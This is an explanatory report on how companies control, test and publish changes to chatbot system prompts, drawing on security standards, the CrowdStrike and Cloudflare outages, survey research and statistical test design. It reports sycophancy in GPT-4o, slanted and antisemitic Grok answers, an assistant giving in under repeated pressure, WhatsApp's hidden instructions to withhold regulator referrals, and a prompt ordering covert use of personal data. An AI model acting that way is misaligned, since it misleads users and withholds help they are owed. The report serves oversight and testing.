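Each control has optional additions. Whether an organisation must adopt the controls or their additions depends on what kind of organisation it is and whom it serves. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, sorts its requirements into classes, of which Class D is the most demanding. The table follows FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*.

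| Control | What it requires | FedRAMP classes that include it |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | Review, approve and record changes | C and D |
| CM-3(1) | Software blocks a change until the right people approve it | D |
| CM-3(2) | Test and document a change before completing it | C and D |
| CM-4 | Analyse the impact first | B, C and D |
| CM-4(1) | Do the analysis in a separate test environment | D |
| CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | B, C and D |
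| CM-5(4) | Two people must authorise a change | None |

Even for government work, FedRAMP does not include the addition that requires two people to authorise a change. Federal agencies apply the NIST catalogue under information security law and extend it to others. The U.S. Department of Education (2023), for example, requires its employees, contractors and outside service providers to comply with its version of the controls, including for cloud services. Some states also apply the controls. Tarleton State University's *CM-3* applies the change control under a Texas state standard and says that the process should cover how staff classify changes and deploy emergency ones. An AI company that sells a chatbot to an agency may therefore have to control changes to that service, but the NIST catalogue does not require it to do so for its consumer chatbot.

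CM-3 is of limited use for prompts because each organisation decides which types of change to control, and could leave prompts out. Another limit is that CM-3 requires reviewers to consider security and privacy, but nothing else. If somebody did edit America.gov's prompt to make the chatbot avoid questions about the 2020 election, a reviewer could have approved the edit without breaching CM-3, because the edit didn't threaten security or privacy.

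SOC 2 is a type of audit report that technology companies show to their customers, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under criterion CC8.1, a company should authorise, document, test, approve and implement changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures in a way that meets its objectives. OpenAI's security commitment for its more dangerous models uses nearly the same verbs. No general law requires a SOC 2 report, but a business customer may refuse to sign a contract without one. The auditor judges whether the company's controls serve the objectives the company has set, which need not include political balance.

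A company can adopt all, part or none of ITIL, unless it has promised a customer otherwise. None of the three standards requires companies to tell the public about changes. SP 800-53 even instructs organisations to protect their configuration management plans from unauthorised disclosure.

### What a staged rollout saves

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, each with a different person, and a bad prompt edit harms one person in 10,000. Releasing the edit to everyone would harm 1,000 people on the first day, while releasing it to 1% of conversations would harm about 10.

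The benefit of a gradual release over a longer period depends on how fast the company widens it. The next table assumes that nobody notices the problem for four days, which is how long the length limits in Claude Code lasted.

| How the company releases the edit | People harmed on day one | People harmed by the end of day four |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| To 1%, 10%, 50% and then everyone, a day at each stage | 10 | 1,610 |
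| To 1% for all four days | 10 | 40 |

A staged release protects people only if someone detects the harm while the release is still small, and rare harm is harder to detect in a small release. A company that widens the release every day on schedule without finding the fault loses most of the benefit. If one harmed person in twenty complains, a 1% release has about a 60% chance of producing no complaints on the first day, while a full release would produce about 50. A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear, on average, once every hundred days in a 1% release.

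Staged rollouts catch common effects much more easily than rare ones. If an edit makes the chatbot refuse noticeably more questions, the company can compare 100,000 conversations on the new prompt with millions on the old one and see the difference within a day. Staged rollouts are therefore good protection against an edit like the one that made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations, but weaker against one that occasionally makes a chatbot give a suicidal user worse advice.

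### CrowdStrike's untested field

The best evidence for treating configuration as carefully as code comes from companies that failed to do so. CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. Before July 2024, the company updated it in two ways. CrowdStrike put new program code through automated and manual tests, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released "Rapid Response Content", which tells the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, without those stages, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

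At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a content update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but that did not fix computers that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, though many of them ran critical services. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running CrowdStrike's Falcon software were online.

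The cause was a mismatch between two numbers. A new type of content had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this survived several checks:

- The automated tests used 12 cases. In all of them the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value.
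- The program that validates new content assumed that 21 values would be available, so it approved the faulty update.
- A stress test in March 2024 also passed, and four earlier pieces of content of the same type had worked in service.

The 19 July update was the first to require a specific value in the 21st field. The program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had tests, but it relied partly on its earlier successes and did not test each new piece of content on a running copy of the program. It now tests every piece and releases it in stages, pausing after each stage to collect data. If the first stage had covered 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, giving CrowdStrike a clear reason to stop.

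In its report, CrowdStrike says that the content "is configuration data; it is not code", which explains why the company treated it differently from code. The content still crashed people's computers, and an AI company that regards a prompt as mere text could make the same mistake.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025 it had what it called its worst outage since 2019. Engineers had been gradually changing the permissions on a database, which caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, and the software that read it could accept no more than 200. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the oversized file went to every machine on the network and the software failed.

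Engineers rolled out the database change in stages, but the file it altered was not released in stages. The system produced a new file every five minutes, which was good or bad depending on which part of the database answered the query. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They took about three hours to restore most traffic. Grok's July 2025 failure also began with an update that unintentionally affected another part of the system.

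The outage on 5 December was shorter, but its causes are more relevant to how companies classify changes. To protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, Cloudflare used its gradual release system to raise a limit on how much data its firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the higher limit, so engineers switched it off. They expected no effect on customers and used a faster system that reaches every server within seconds. This second change triggered an error that had been in the code for years. Sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

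The engineers had followed the written procedure for switching something off quickly. Cloudflare had used that procedure safely many times, but never on this kind of rule. A list of pre-approved changes has the same weakness, because a company can only add a type of change to the list based on past experience with it.

Both outages began with changes meant to improve security, and Cloudflare valued its fast configuration system for making such changes. But in *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment to the whole network "is rarely necessary". It decided to release configuration changes the way it already released software. Each team defines measures of success and failure in advance, the release widens step by step, and an automated system reverses it if a measure shows a problem.

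By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a tool that releases most internal configuration changes in stages, and had started a company-wide change log. It also rehearsed its emergency procedures with more than 200 staff, because its security rules had slowed engineers down during the outages. One of its systems, which already released changes in stages, started more than 50 releases in one week. This is good evidence that staged releases can keep up with frequent edits, at least once a company has built the tools.

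Cloudflare believes the new process would have prevented both global outages. This is plausible because the failures produced errors that monitoring could detect immediately. But it is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical, and neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike has published how many bad changes staging has stopped.

The tools also require a lot of work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, argues that staged configuration makes little sense for smaller companies because this work slows product development. The AI company that supplies a model to a firm like Northline could more easily build staging into its service and let customers use it.

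### Approval boards and the DORA surveys

The outages support staging and automatic rollback. They say much less about approval, and the best-known research on approval is discouraging. For its 2019 report, DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people who worked in or with software teams. It asked whether significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. It also sorted the respondents' teams into four groups, from "low" to "elite", using four measures:

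- how often the team released changes
- how long a finished change took to reach users
- how long the team took to restore service after a failure
- what share of changes failed

DORA's survey respondents whose organisations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with a lower rate of failed changes. It did find support for the possible explanation that more approvals slow a team down, leading it to release larger, riskier batches less often. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group.

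*Accelerate*, an earlier book based on DORA's research, similarly reports that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and had no correlation with the failure rate. The book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. The same research group produced both results with similar methods, so the book is not independent confirmation.

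These surveys can show correlations among respondents, but not that approval boards cause poor results. DORA surveyed everyone at a single point in time, so it could not tell whether the boards or the poor results came first. A company may set up a board because its software keeps failing, and DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. Large enterprises also performed worse than smaller ones in the survey and are more likely to have heavy procedures, but something else about their size may explain their results.

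Part of the 2.6 figure is close to true by definition, because two of the four measures concern speed and waiting for a board to approve changes takes time. The finding about failure rates is therefore more important, but DORA only failed to find a benefit, which is weaker than proof that there is none. DORA also recruited people through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so its sample probably leans towards teams that already knew and liked its approach. Its claim that adding heavier approvals "will make things worse" goes further than its data allow.

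Still, anyone who wants to require approval from outside the team has to explain why it would work for prompts when the largest surveys found no such benefit for software. A regulator that had to approve each edit would resemble a change advisory board, but would be further from the product. DORA does recommend approval by a colleague, together with automated tests, as the better way to separate duties.

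Colleagues who review changes may be running short of time, though. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that AI-written changes were putting pressure on reviewers. DORA's 2025 survey again linked AI use to less stable software delivery, and Google Cloud (2025) explained that more changes lead to instability where testing and version control are weak. If AI tools also draft prompt edits, a rule requiring a human signature could lead reviewers to sign many edits they have barely read.

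### Where a prompt differs from code

All this evidence concerns software that crashes, stops or slows down. In December 2025, Cloudflare's servers returned error codes after a change, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes of it. A flattering or slanted answer produces no error code, because the server has still received a question and sent a reply as it should.

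An AI company therefore has to monitor something else, such as complaints, thumbs-down ratings or the share of users who give up. These measures can be misleading. People in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o, so an automatic rollback based on their ratings would have left it in place. DORA's surveys may also miss a chatbot that has begun to favour one party, because they count a change as failed only if it degrades the service and needs a repair.

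A chatbot's answers also vary. An ordinary program that passes a test will usually pass it again if nobody has changed it, but a chatbot may answer the same question well nine times and badly the tenth. A single pass shows little, so a company has to repeat its tests and decide how many bad answers it will accept.

A line in a prompt can also affect tasks that seem unrelated to it. Anthropic's limits on the length of Claude Code's messages made it worse at programming, which an impact analysis that covered only wordiness would not have predicted. Programmers who change a function can search for every part of the program that uses it, but nobody can search a model for every behaviour that depends on a sentence. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree, since a change to database permissions at Cloudflare brought down websites in a way its engineers hadn't foreseen. They could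 trace the cause afterwards, line by line, whereas engineers who remove a sentence from a prompt can see what changes but often can't say why.

There may also be no agreed standard for a correct answer. Once CrowdStrike's engineers knew that one part of the system expected 21 values and another supplied 20, it was clearly a fault. An instruction at Northline to offer vouchers before refunds is harder to judge. The sales department might count every accepted voucher as a success, while a passenger who was owed cash would call it a trick. No test can settle that until Northline or a law on passengers' rights sets a standard for what the assistant owes the passenger.

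Change control works least well against an edit that the company's leaders want. Separation of duties protects a company from an employee who acts alone, and it might have stopped the edits to Grok in February and May 2025 if xAI had enforced it. But it assumes that the reviewer would object. If a chief executive asks for a prompt that favours a candidate, the request has a stated reason and the reviewer has a strong incentive to approve it. The edit then passes its tests because the chatbot favours the candidate as intended, and the staged rollout shows no unexpected effects. The log would list everyone who took part, but only people with access could read it.

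## Whether tests before release can catch a bad prompt change

Testers check a prompt edit by comparing a chatbot's answers before and after it. They are more likely to find a problem if the edit changes the answers a lot and if they ask questions that bring the problem out.

### How far edits move a model's answers

In 2025 the New York Times tested how xAI's edits to Grok's system prompt had changed its answers. Reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive system prompts xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData, a statistics site, quotes the newspaper's finding that answers to about a third had moved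 to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which included an instruction to be politically incorrect, it answered that the data pointed to the left. A business version that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

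This is good evidence that prompt edits can shift political answers, provided the model behind the API stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about the size of the shifts, because a slight move counts the same as a complete reversal. An average over all 41 questions would have hidden part of the change, since moves to the left cancel out moves to the right.

xAI could have run the same questions before each release, but the results might not have stopped anything. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's (New England Public Media (2025) reported the exchange). A test would have shown that edit working as intended.

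Even one added sentence can have a measurable effect. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) wrote pairs of short system prompts, one neutral and one with a religious or political slant. They asked each model five general questions several times under each prompt and converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning. They shuffled the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the method correctly classified 95% to 100% of the pairs as changed or unchanged.

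In the political experiment, the slanted prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, and the questions didn't mention it either. The method still caught at least 61 of the 62 edits for each model. It also caught all 37 edits in a trial that used Grok 4's real, much longer prompt, with no false alarms in 13 unchanged pairs. It detects whether answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse. A company could use it on subjects that an edit isn't supposed to affect.

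Edits that keep the same meaning usually matter less. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 wordings of the instructions on seven models and six sets of questions. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings under a rigid scoring method. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. When another AI model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

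However, human markers in the same study found that on 27% of questions, the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. A stable average can therefore hide many changes in individual answers. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to choose 20 genes from a list, using two prompts with similar meanings. It found that the two selections overlapped almost completely for some models and hardly at all for others, even where each prompt gave very consistent results when repeated. Running one prompt many times would not have revealed this difference.

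*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) summarises earlier studies which found that the order of examples and the position of information in a prompt can also change the results. Those studies date from 2021 to 2024, so newer models may be less sensitive to such changes.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on real edits by working developers. It tested two past revisions of the prompt for mini-SWE-agent, an open-source programming assistant, by running the old and new versions on 500 software problems with the model Devstral Small 2. One revision mostly reworded the instructions for handing in finished work, and the success rate fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. The other raised the rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, but it also changed how the model sends commands to the computer, so the wording alone may not explain the gain.

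Muse and colleagues divided the 500 problems into 60 groups, and 12 of the groups had more failures even after the successful revision. Chance could explain some of these increases, because the groups averaged about eight problems each and one extra failure was enough to count. But a company that looked only at the total would have had no reason to check those groups.

### A test programme for one edit

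Northline's two hundred questions about refunds and injuries were a sensible start, but they did not cover wheelchair users. A fuller set of tests would vary the subject, the user and the length of the conversation.

| Test | What Northline would do | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | Ask the same refund questions after every edit | The assistant leaves out the claim deadline |
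| Safety set | Describe injuries, threats and distress | The emergency number comes last |
| Political-balance set | Ask about a rail strike from the union's side and from the employer's | One side gets a fuller defence |
| Long conversations | Repeat a refused request over many turns | The assistant gives in on the sixth turn |
| Several languages | Ask the same questions in Polish and Urdu | The refund rules are right only in English |
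| Adversarial users | Try to obtain another passenger's booking | The assistant reveals the name and seat |
| Removal of one line at a time | Rerun the tests without each line in turn | A line about tone turns out to cause wrong answers |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests automatically whenever the prompt changes. The set would combine core tasks with past failures and check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and bias. The new answers need not match the old ones word for word. Using the same tests each time makes versions comparable, but engineers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes may fit it to those tests. Northline would therefore also need some new tests for each edit.

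Long conversations matter because a model may hold its position at first and then yield. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulated user stated a political identity, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for an answer. Grok 3 took a position in 8% or fewer of its answers to the opening question and the first push, so a test that stopped there would have recorded mostly refusals. Grok 4.3's answers about guns also mirrored the user's identity on abortion, which no other system in the study did. A political test with a single anonymous user would miss this tailoring. The study compares models rather than prompts, but the same test would work on a prompt edit.

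Removing one line at a time helped Anthropic find the length limits that had passed its tests for Claude Code, but this method requires more test runs when prompts are long and edits are large. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared Claude's published prompts, which averaged about 3,000 words in the recent releases it examined. From one release to the next, Anthropic added or removed about 1,300 to 1,400 words, counting each replaced word as one removal and one addition.

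Some lines may also cause harm only in combination with others. Testers can remove each line of a 100-instruction prompt in turn, but the prompt has 4,950 pairs of lines. Patsakis and colleagues collected 407 prompts, most of them leaked, and 286 of the 407 had instructions to be both brief and thorough. These instructions don't always conflict, since a prompt can call for short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones. But an edit that strengthens one instruction may weaken the other, so testers have to run the whole prompt, including any text that software adds automatically.

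### When another model does the marking

Thousands of answers are too many for people to mark, and simple software can't mark them because a chatbot can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Companies therefore often use another AI model to grade them. The grader receives the question, the chatbot's answer and either a correct answer or a list of criteria, and returns a mark.

AI grading works well when there is a correct answer. Hua and colleagues found that the AI grader's verdicts closely matched the majority view of human markers, and that replacing Google's grader with OpenAI's barely changed the scores. Tone and political balance are harder to grade because people disagree about the standard to apply. The two AI judges in Ferrara's study, for example, disagreed widely about how far compressing Gemma had made it endorse stereotypes.

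A grader also has its own prompt, whose wording can affect the scores. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. If a company edits the grader's prompt and the chatbot's prompt in the same week, it cannot tell which edit changed the scores. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) advises developers to monitor graders for consistency and bias.

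Random marking errors make a real decline look smaller. Suppose an edit lowers the share of good answers from 80% to 77%, and the grader misjudges one in ten good answers and one in ten bad ones. The measured scores will be 74% and 71.6%, so a fall of 3 points looks like a fall of 2.4.

Systematic errors are worse, because more tests won't remove them. A grader biased toward agreeable answers would probably have passed the sycophantic GPT-4o. People need to grade a sample of the answers themselves, including some that the grader passed.

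### How many tests a small decline requires

A fall from 80% to 77% is similar in size to the loss Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to work out how many tasks a test needs to detect a difference like this. Suppose a company accepts a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and wants to catch a real fall of this size four times in five. If it gives each version of the prompt a separate random set of tasks, the number per version is:

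n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The first bracket reflects the two error rates the company has chosen, and the second reflects how much individual results vary. The 0.03 is the difference the company wants to detect. Because that difference is squared, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

With only 300 tasks per version, the company would detect the fall about one time in seven. Such a test would satisfy a law that required only "testing", although it would usually miss the problem. A grader that misjudges one answer in ten would raise the number of tasks needed per version from 2,940 to about 5,400.

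The company can do much better by giving both versions the same tasks, which removes most of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. The comparison then depends on how many tasks change from success to failure or the reverse. The next table applies the formula from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) to the same fall from 80% to 77%.

| Design | Different tasks needed | Total runs over both versions |
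|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | 5,880 | 5,880 |
| Same tasks; the edit spoils 10% and fixes 7% | About 1,475 | About 2,950 |
| Same tasks; the edit spoils 5% and fixes 2% | About 600 | About 1,200 |

Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically cut the number of tasks per model by a factor of 2.15. Two versions of a prompt for the same model may agree more often than two different models do, which would make the reduction larger.

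Muse and colleagues measured a 5.8-point fall. If they had used a separate set of 500 problems for each prompt, that result would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But they ran both prompts on the same problems, so a paired analysis could well be conclusive.

Asking each question several times also helps, because a chatbot's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, adding new questions helps more.

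However, a translated question adds less evidence than a new one. Miller examined a mathematics test that puts 250 problems into ten languages. The uncertainty in the score was almost twice what 2,500 unrelated questions would have given, so the test was about as informative as 700 unrelated questions. A company that translates its refund questions into Polish learns whether the assistant works in Polish, but it has less evidence about refunds than the total number of questions suggests.

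Checking many subjects separately creates false alarms. If a company tests 60 groups of questions at the one-in-twenty threshold, it should expect about three warnings even when the edit changed nothing. It can retest the flagged groups with new questions before deciding.

A large company can afford tests of this size. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), 2,000 runs of a programming assistant cost about $1,600, or 80 cents each. At that price, the paired test with 1,475 tasks would cost about $2,400, and short chat answers should cost much less. Repeating the test 100 times, with a different line of the prompt removed each time, would add at least $118,000, which few companies would pay for every edit.

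Companies can save money by running only some of the tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari and Olsthoorn, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks in ten benchmarks. A method that classifies tasks by their characteristics estimated the overall success rate best in five of the ten. A small sample is useful for a quick check while someone is drafting an edit, but it is more likely to leave out the one group of questions that the model answers worse after the edit.

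### Rare failures

A chatbot can pass a test with no failures and still fail sometimes after release. Suppose it gives no harmful answers in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations. If 0.1% of all its conversations contained a harmful answer, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting this result, so the test can't confidently rule out a rate just below 0.1%. At 10 million conversations a day, a 0.1% rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers daily.

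| Conversations tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | About 100,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1,000 |
| 30 million | About 0.00001% | About 1 |

The last row amounts to about three days of the chatbot's entire traffic, so random testing before release cannot give that assurance at a reasonable cost. The figures also apply only if the test conversations resemble real ones. For example, if none of the test conversations are in Urdu, the figures don't apply to people who write in Urdu.

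Testers are much more likely to catch a bad edit if they know which kinds of conversations to test. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 reports an injury, and an edit makes the assistant mishandle one in ten of those reports. The edit then harms one conversation in 10,000. A test of 3,000 random conversations would have only a 26% chance of including such a case, while a test of 30 conversations about injuries would have a 96% chance. Safety sets and adversarial testers are valuable for this reason, but they work only for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Companies have to rely on staged rollouts and complaints to find the rest.

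### What developers do in practice

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Programmers attach a short message to each batch of changes they save, but only 21.9% of the messages in the study mentioned that a prompt had changed. Most of those were as vague as "Update prompts".

Some edits contradicted the rest of the prompt. In one project, somebody changed the number of lines of code to write at a time from 400 to 150, but left a later line asking for "the next 400 lines". Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 such inconsistencies, all of which a careful reader could have found without running any tests.

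They then tried to check whether edits had done what the developers intended. Of 101 projects that had documented their prompt changes, only seven had usable tests or sample inputs. The edit worked as intended in four, made no difference in two and had an unintended effect in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, so the scarcity of tests is the stronger finding. However, these were open-source projects from before August 2024, and large AI companies may do much better.

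*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that projects building AI agents relied mainly on conventional regression tests and tested much less systematically for attacks hidden in web pages or files, and for behaviour that emerges over several steps.

### Which failures tests would have caught

Tests would probably have caught the May 2025 edit that made Grok bring up South Africa. A few dozen questions about sport and television should have been enough, since the fault appeared in answers to ordinary questions. Tests are also good at finding broken formats, missing facts and sudden increases in refusals. They can also find a moderate loss of skill, such as the one in Claude Code, if the company uses enough tasks of the right kind.

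Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 would have been harder to catch. Grok was matching the tone of other people's posts, so polite test questions might have produced polite answers, and testers would have needed to test it on hostile threads.

A larger sample would not have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI wasn't testing for it. Other harms may develop too slowly to appear during any test before release. If a change in tone makes some people dependent on a chatbot over several months, a simulated conversation of fifty turns is unlikely to show it.

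Tests can measure a deliberate slant, but they can't stop a company from releasing it.

Companies could settle much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing records they may already have: how many prompt edits they tested in a year, how many failed, and how many they released and later reversed. For each reversal, outsiders would also need to know what the tests covered and how many tasks they used. Anyone could then compare the faults that tests caught with those that users found later.

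Faults that nobody noticed would be missing from such records, but companies could estimate how many faults their tests miss by planting some. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) did this with the code that connects AI agents to their models, and the projects' existing tests missed about two-thirds of the planted faults. An AI company could do the same with private copies of its system prompt, by deleting a safety instruction or adding a sentence that favours one party, and then publish the share of these changes that its tests detected.

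## What publishing prompts achieves and what it risks

A company's testers find faults only in the subjects they think to ask about. If the company publishes its prompt, people who know other subjects can check it too. What they learn depends on who they are and on whether the company publishes only the current text or also a dated history of changes and its test results.

| Audience | Current text | Dated history of changes | Test results |
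|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Learn of a rule that affects them, such as a ban on discussing a subject | Find out why a familiar assistant has started to behave differently | Decide whether to rely on the assistant for a task |
| Researchers and journalists | Compare the instructions with the company's public promises | Run old and new versions and measure the difference | Repeat the tests and look for subjects they left out |
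| Regulators | Spot an instruction that may break the law | Match a change to the date when complaints began | See whether the company released a change despite bad results |

A passenger could read Northline's four-sentence prompt in a few seconds. Anthropic's published prompts run to about 3,000 words, and few people will read one before asking an everyday question. Most users benefit only when someone else reads the prompt and reports what they found. A short notice that the instructions have changed may be more useful to them than the full prompt.

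Developers are an exception, because hidden instructions may interfere with the ones they write. After finding signs that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt to API requests, Willison asked for official documentation and said he would find the prompt much easier to accept if he knew exactly what it contained.

Researchers and journalists benefit most from a dated history of prompts, which let the New York Times compare Grok's prompts. They still have to test how a prompt affects the model. When Grok posted antisemitic replies, the programmer Ian Bicking remarked that a prompt edit couldn't push other companies' models into racism. If he is right, an alarming line may be dangerous only in some products.

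Regulators depend least on publication because they can demand records that nobody else sees. Publishing prompts helps regulators mainly because outsiders who read them can suggest what to investigate.

### What users say they want

For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues first studied the contents of 1,309 system prompts, of which 1,107 came from custom versions of ChatGPT built for a single purpose and only 32 came from official channels. They read 41 official or verifiable prompts line by line, then used a language model to help group the instructions in the whole collection. They identified seven topics: the assistant's role, its abilities, its style, safety and legal limits, technical operation, values, and the quality of answers.

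They then showed 109 people real examples and asked for their views. About 68% definitely wanted some transparency, 21% wanted it only in certain situations, such as when the assistant gave medical or financial advice, and 11% didn't want it. Complete prompts were the most popular format, at 27%, followed by summaries at 23%. About 60% wanted the information when they first used a product, and 55% wanted it after an update.

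Most participants wanted transparency even though many saw merit in the objections. When asked about general arguments against disclosure, 73% accepted that security risks were a valid concern, 57% said the same of misuse and 40% of political weaponisation.

The survey is a limited guide to policy. Its participants all spoke English, mostly used AI at least weekly, and had just spent part of the survey learning about system prompts. It recorded what they said they wanted, and people often ask for information they never open. Other researchers have overstated one result, writing that over 70% named trust as their central reason for wanting transparency. About 74% chose trust, but participants could choose several reasons and picked five on average.

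Neumann and colleagues suggest giving users a "Prompt Quick Guide" of a sentence or two, with the full text available in the settings. They also want companies to carry out an impact assessment when they change a prompt in ways that substantially alter behaviour. The assessment would cover:

- what is changing, and which groups it affects most
- what the company is trading off
- whose views it took into account
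- how it will monitor the effects

If Northline had done this before telling its assistant to offer vouchers ahead of refunds, someone would have had to write down that passengers owed cash could lose out. That might have stopped the edit, or at least left a record that the company knew the risk. The proposal doesn't define "substantially", so a company could avoid the work by calling a change minor.

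### What WhatsApp's help pages contained

On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found instructions for an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. Browsers did not display the text. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's chief executive (Saltman, 2026), describes how the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them.

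Two blocks of the hidden text stood out. The first covered WhatsApp users who had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, lets people delete an account only from inside the app on their main phone, so these users have to wait for automatic deletion, which can take up to a year in the United States. For them, the text read: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The second barred the chatbot from citing privacy laws once a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action, even if the user had raised those laws first.

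*WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News, points out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells people they may complain to a data protection authority. Anyone comparing the two texts could see the conflict without asking the chatbot any questions.

WIRED reported the findings on 19 October. WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson said the company wanted its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice." The hidden text was still there on the evening of 15 October, but Redact found all 102 blocks missing early on 18 October. Copies in the Internet Archive show the deletion page before and after the text disappeared.

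A company can reasonably stop a support chatbot from interpreting the law, but telling a locked-out user where to complain requires no interpretation, and WhatsApp's policy already includes that information. Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot followed them. WhatsApp described the bug as the instructions being visible, so fixing it doesn't establish that the company withdrew them.

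Most of the other blocks were routine, and a few protected users. In one, WhatsApp told the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the label on the hidden text in the page's code included "LLM", for large language model. WhatsApp may have stored the instructions alongside its help articles rather than in the chatbot's main prompt. If so, a law that covered only the main prompt would have missed them.

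A wider audit suggests that such instructions are common. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts from 88 commercial products and classified 3,249 instructions as protective of users or problematic. Nearly every product had at least one protective instruction, and roughly 40% had at least one that worked against users' interests. One prompt instructed the assistant to work a user's personal information into its replies and never reveal that it was doing so.

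But the 40% figure depends on judgement. Lin and colleagues also counted as problematic an instruction to refuse all emotional topics and offer no support. That would be callous in a companion app but might be defensible in a spreadsheet tool. The audit examined what companies wrote, so it doesn't show how many users were harmed.

### How publication could backfire

Publishing a prompt can help people get around it. Suppose Northline tells its assistant to waive the ticket-change fee when a passenger mentions a death in the family. Once that instruction is public, anyone who wants a free change knows what to say. An instruction that lists the signs of a fraudulent refund claim would be even more useful to a fraudster, who could avoid every sign on the list.

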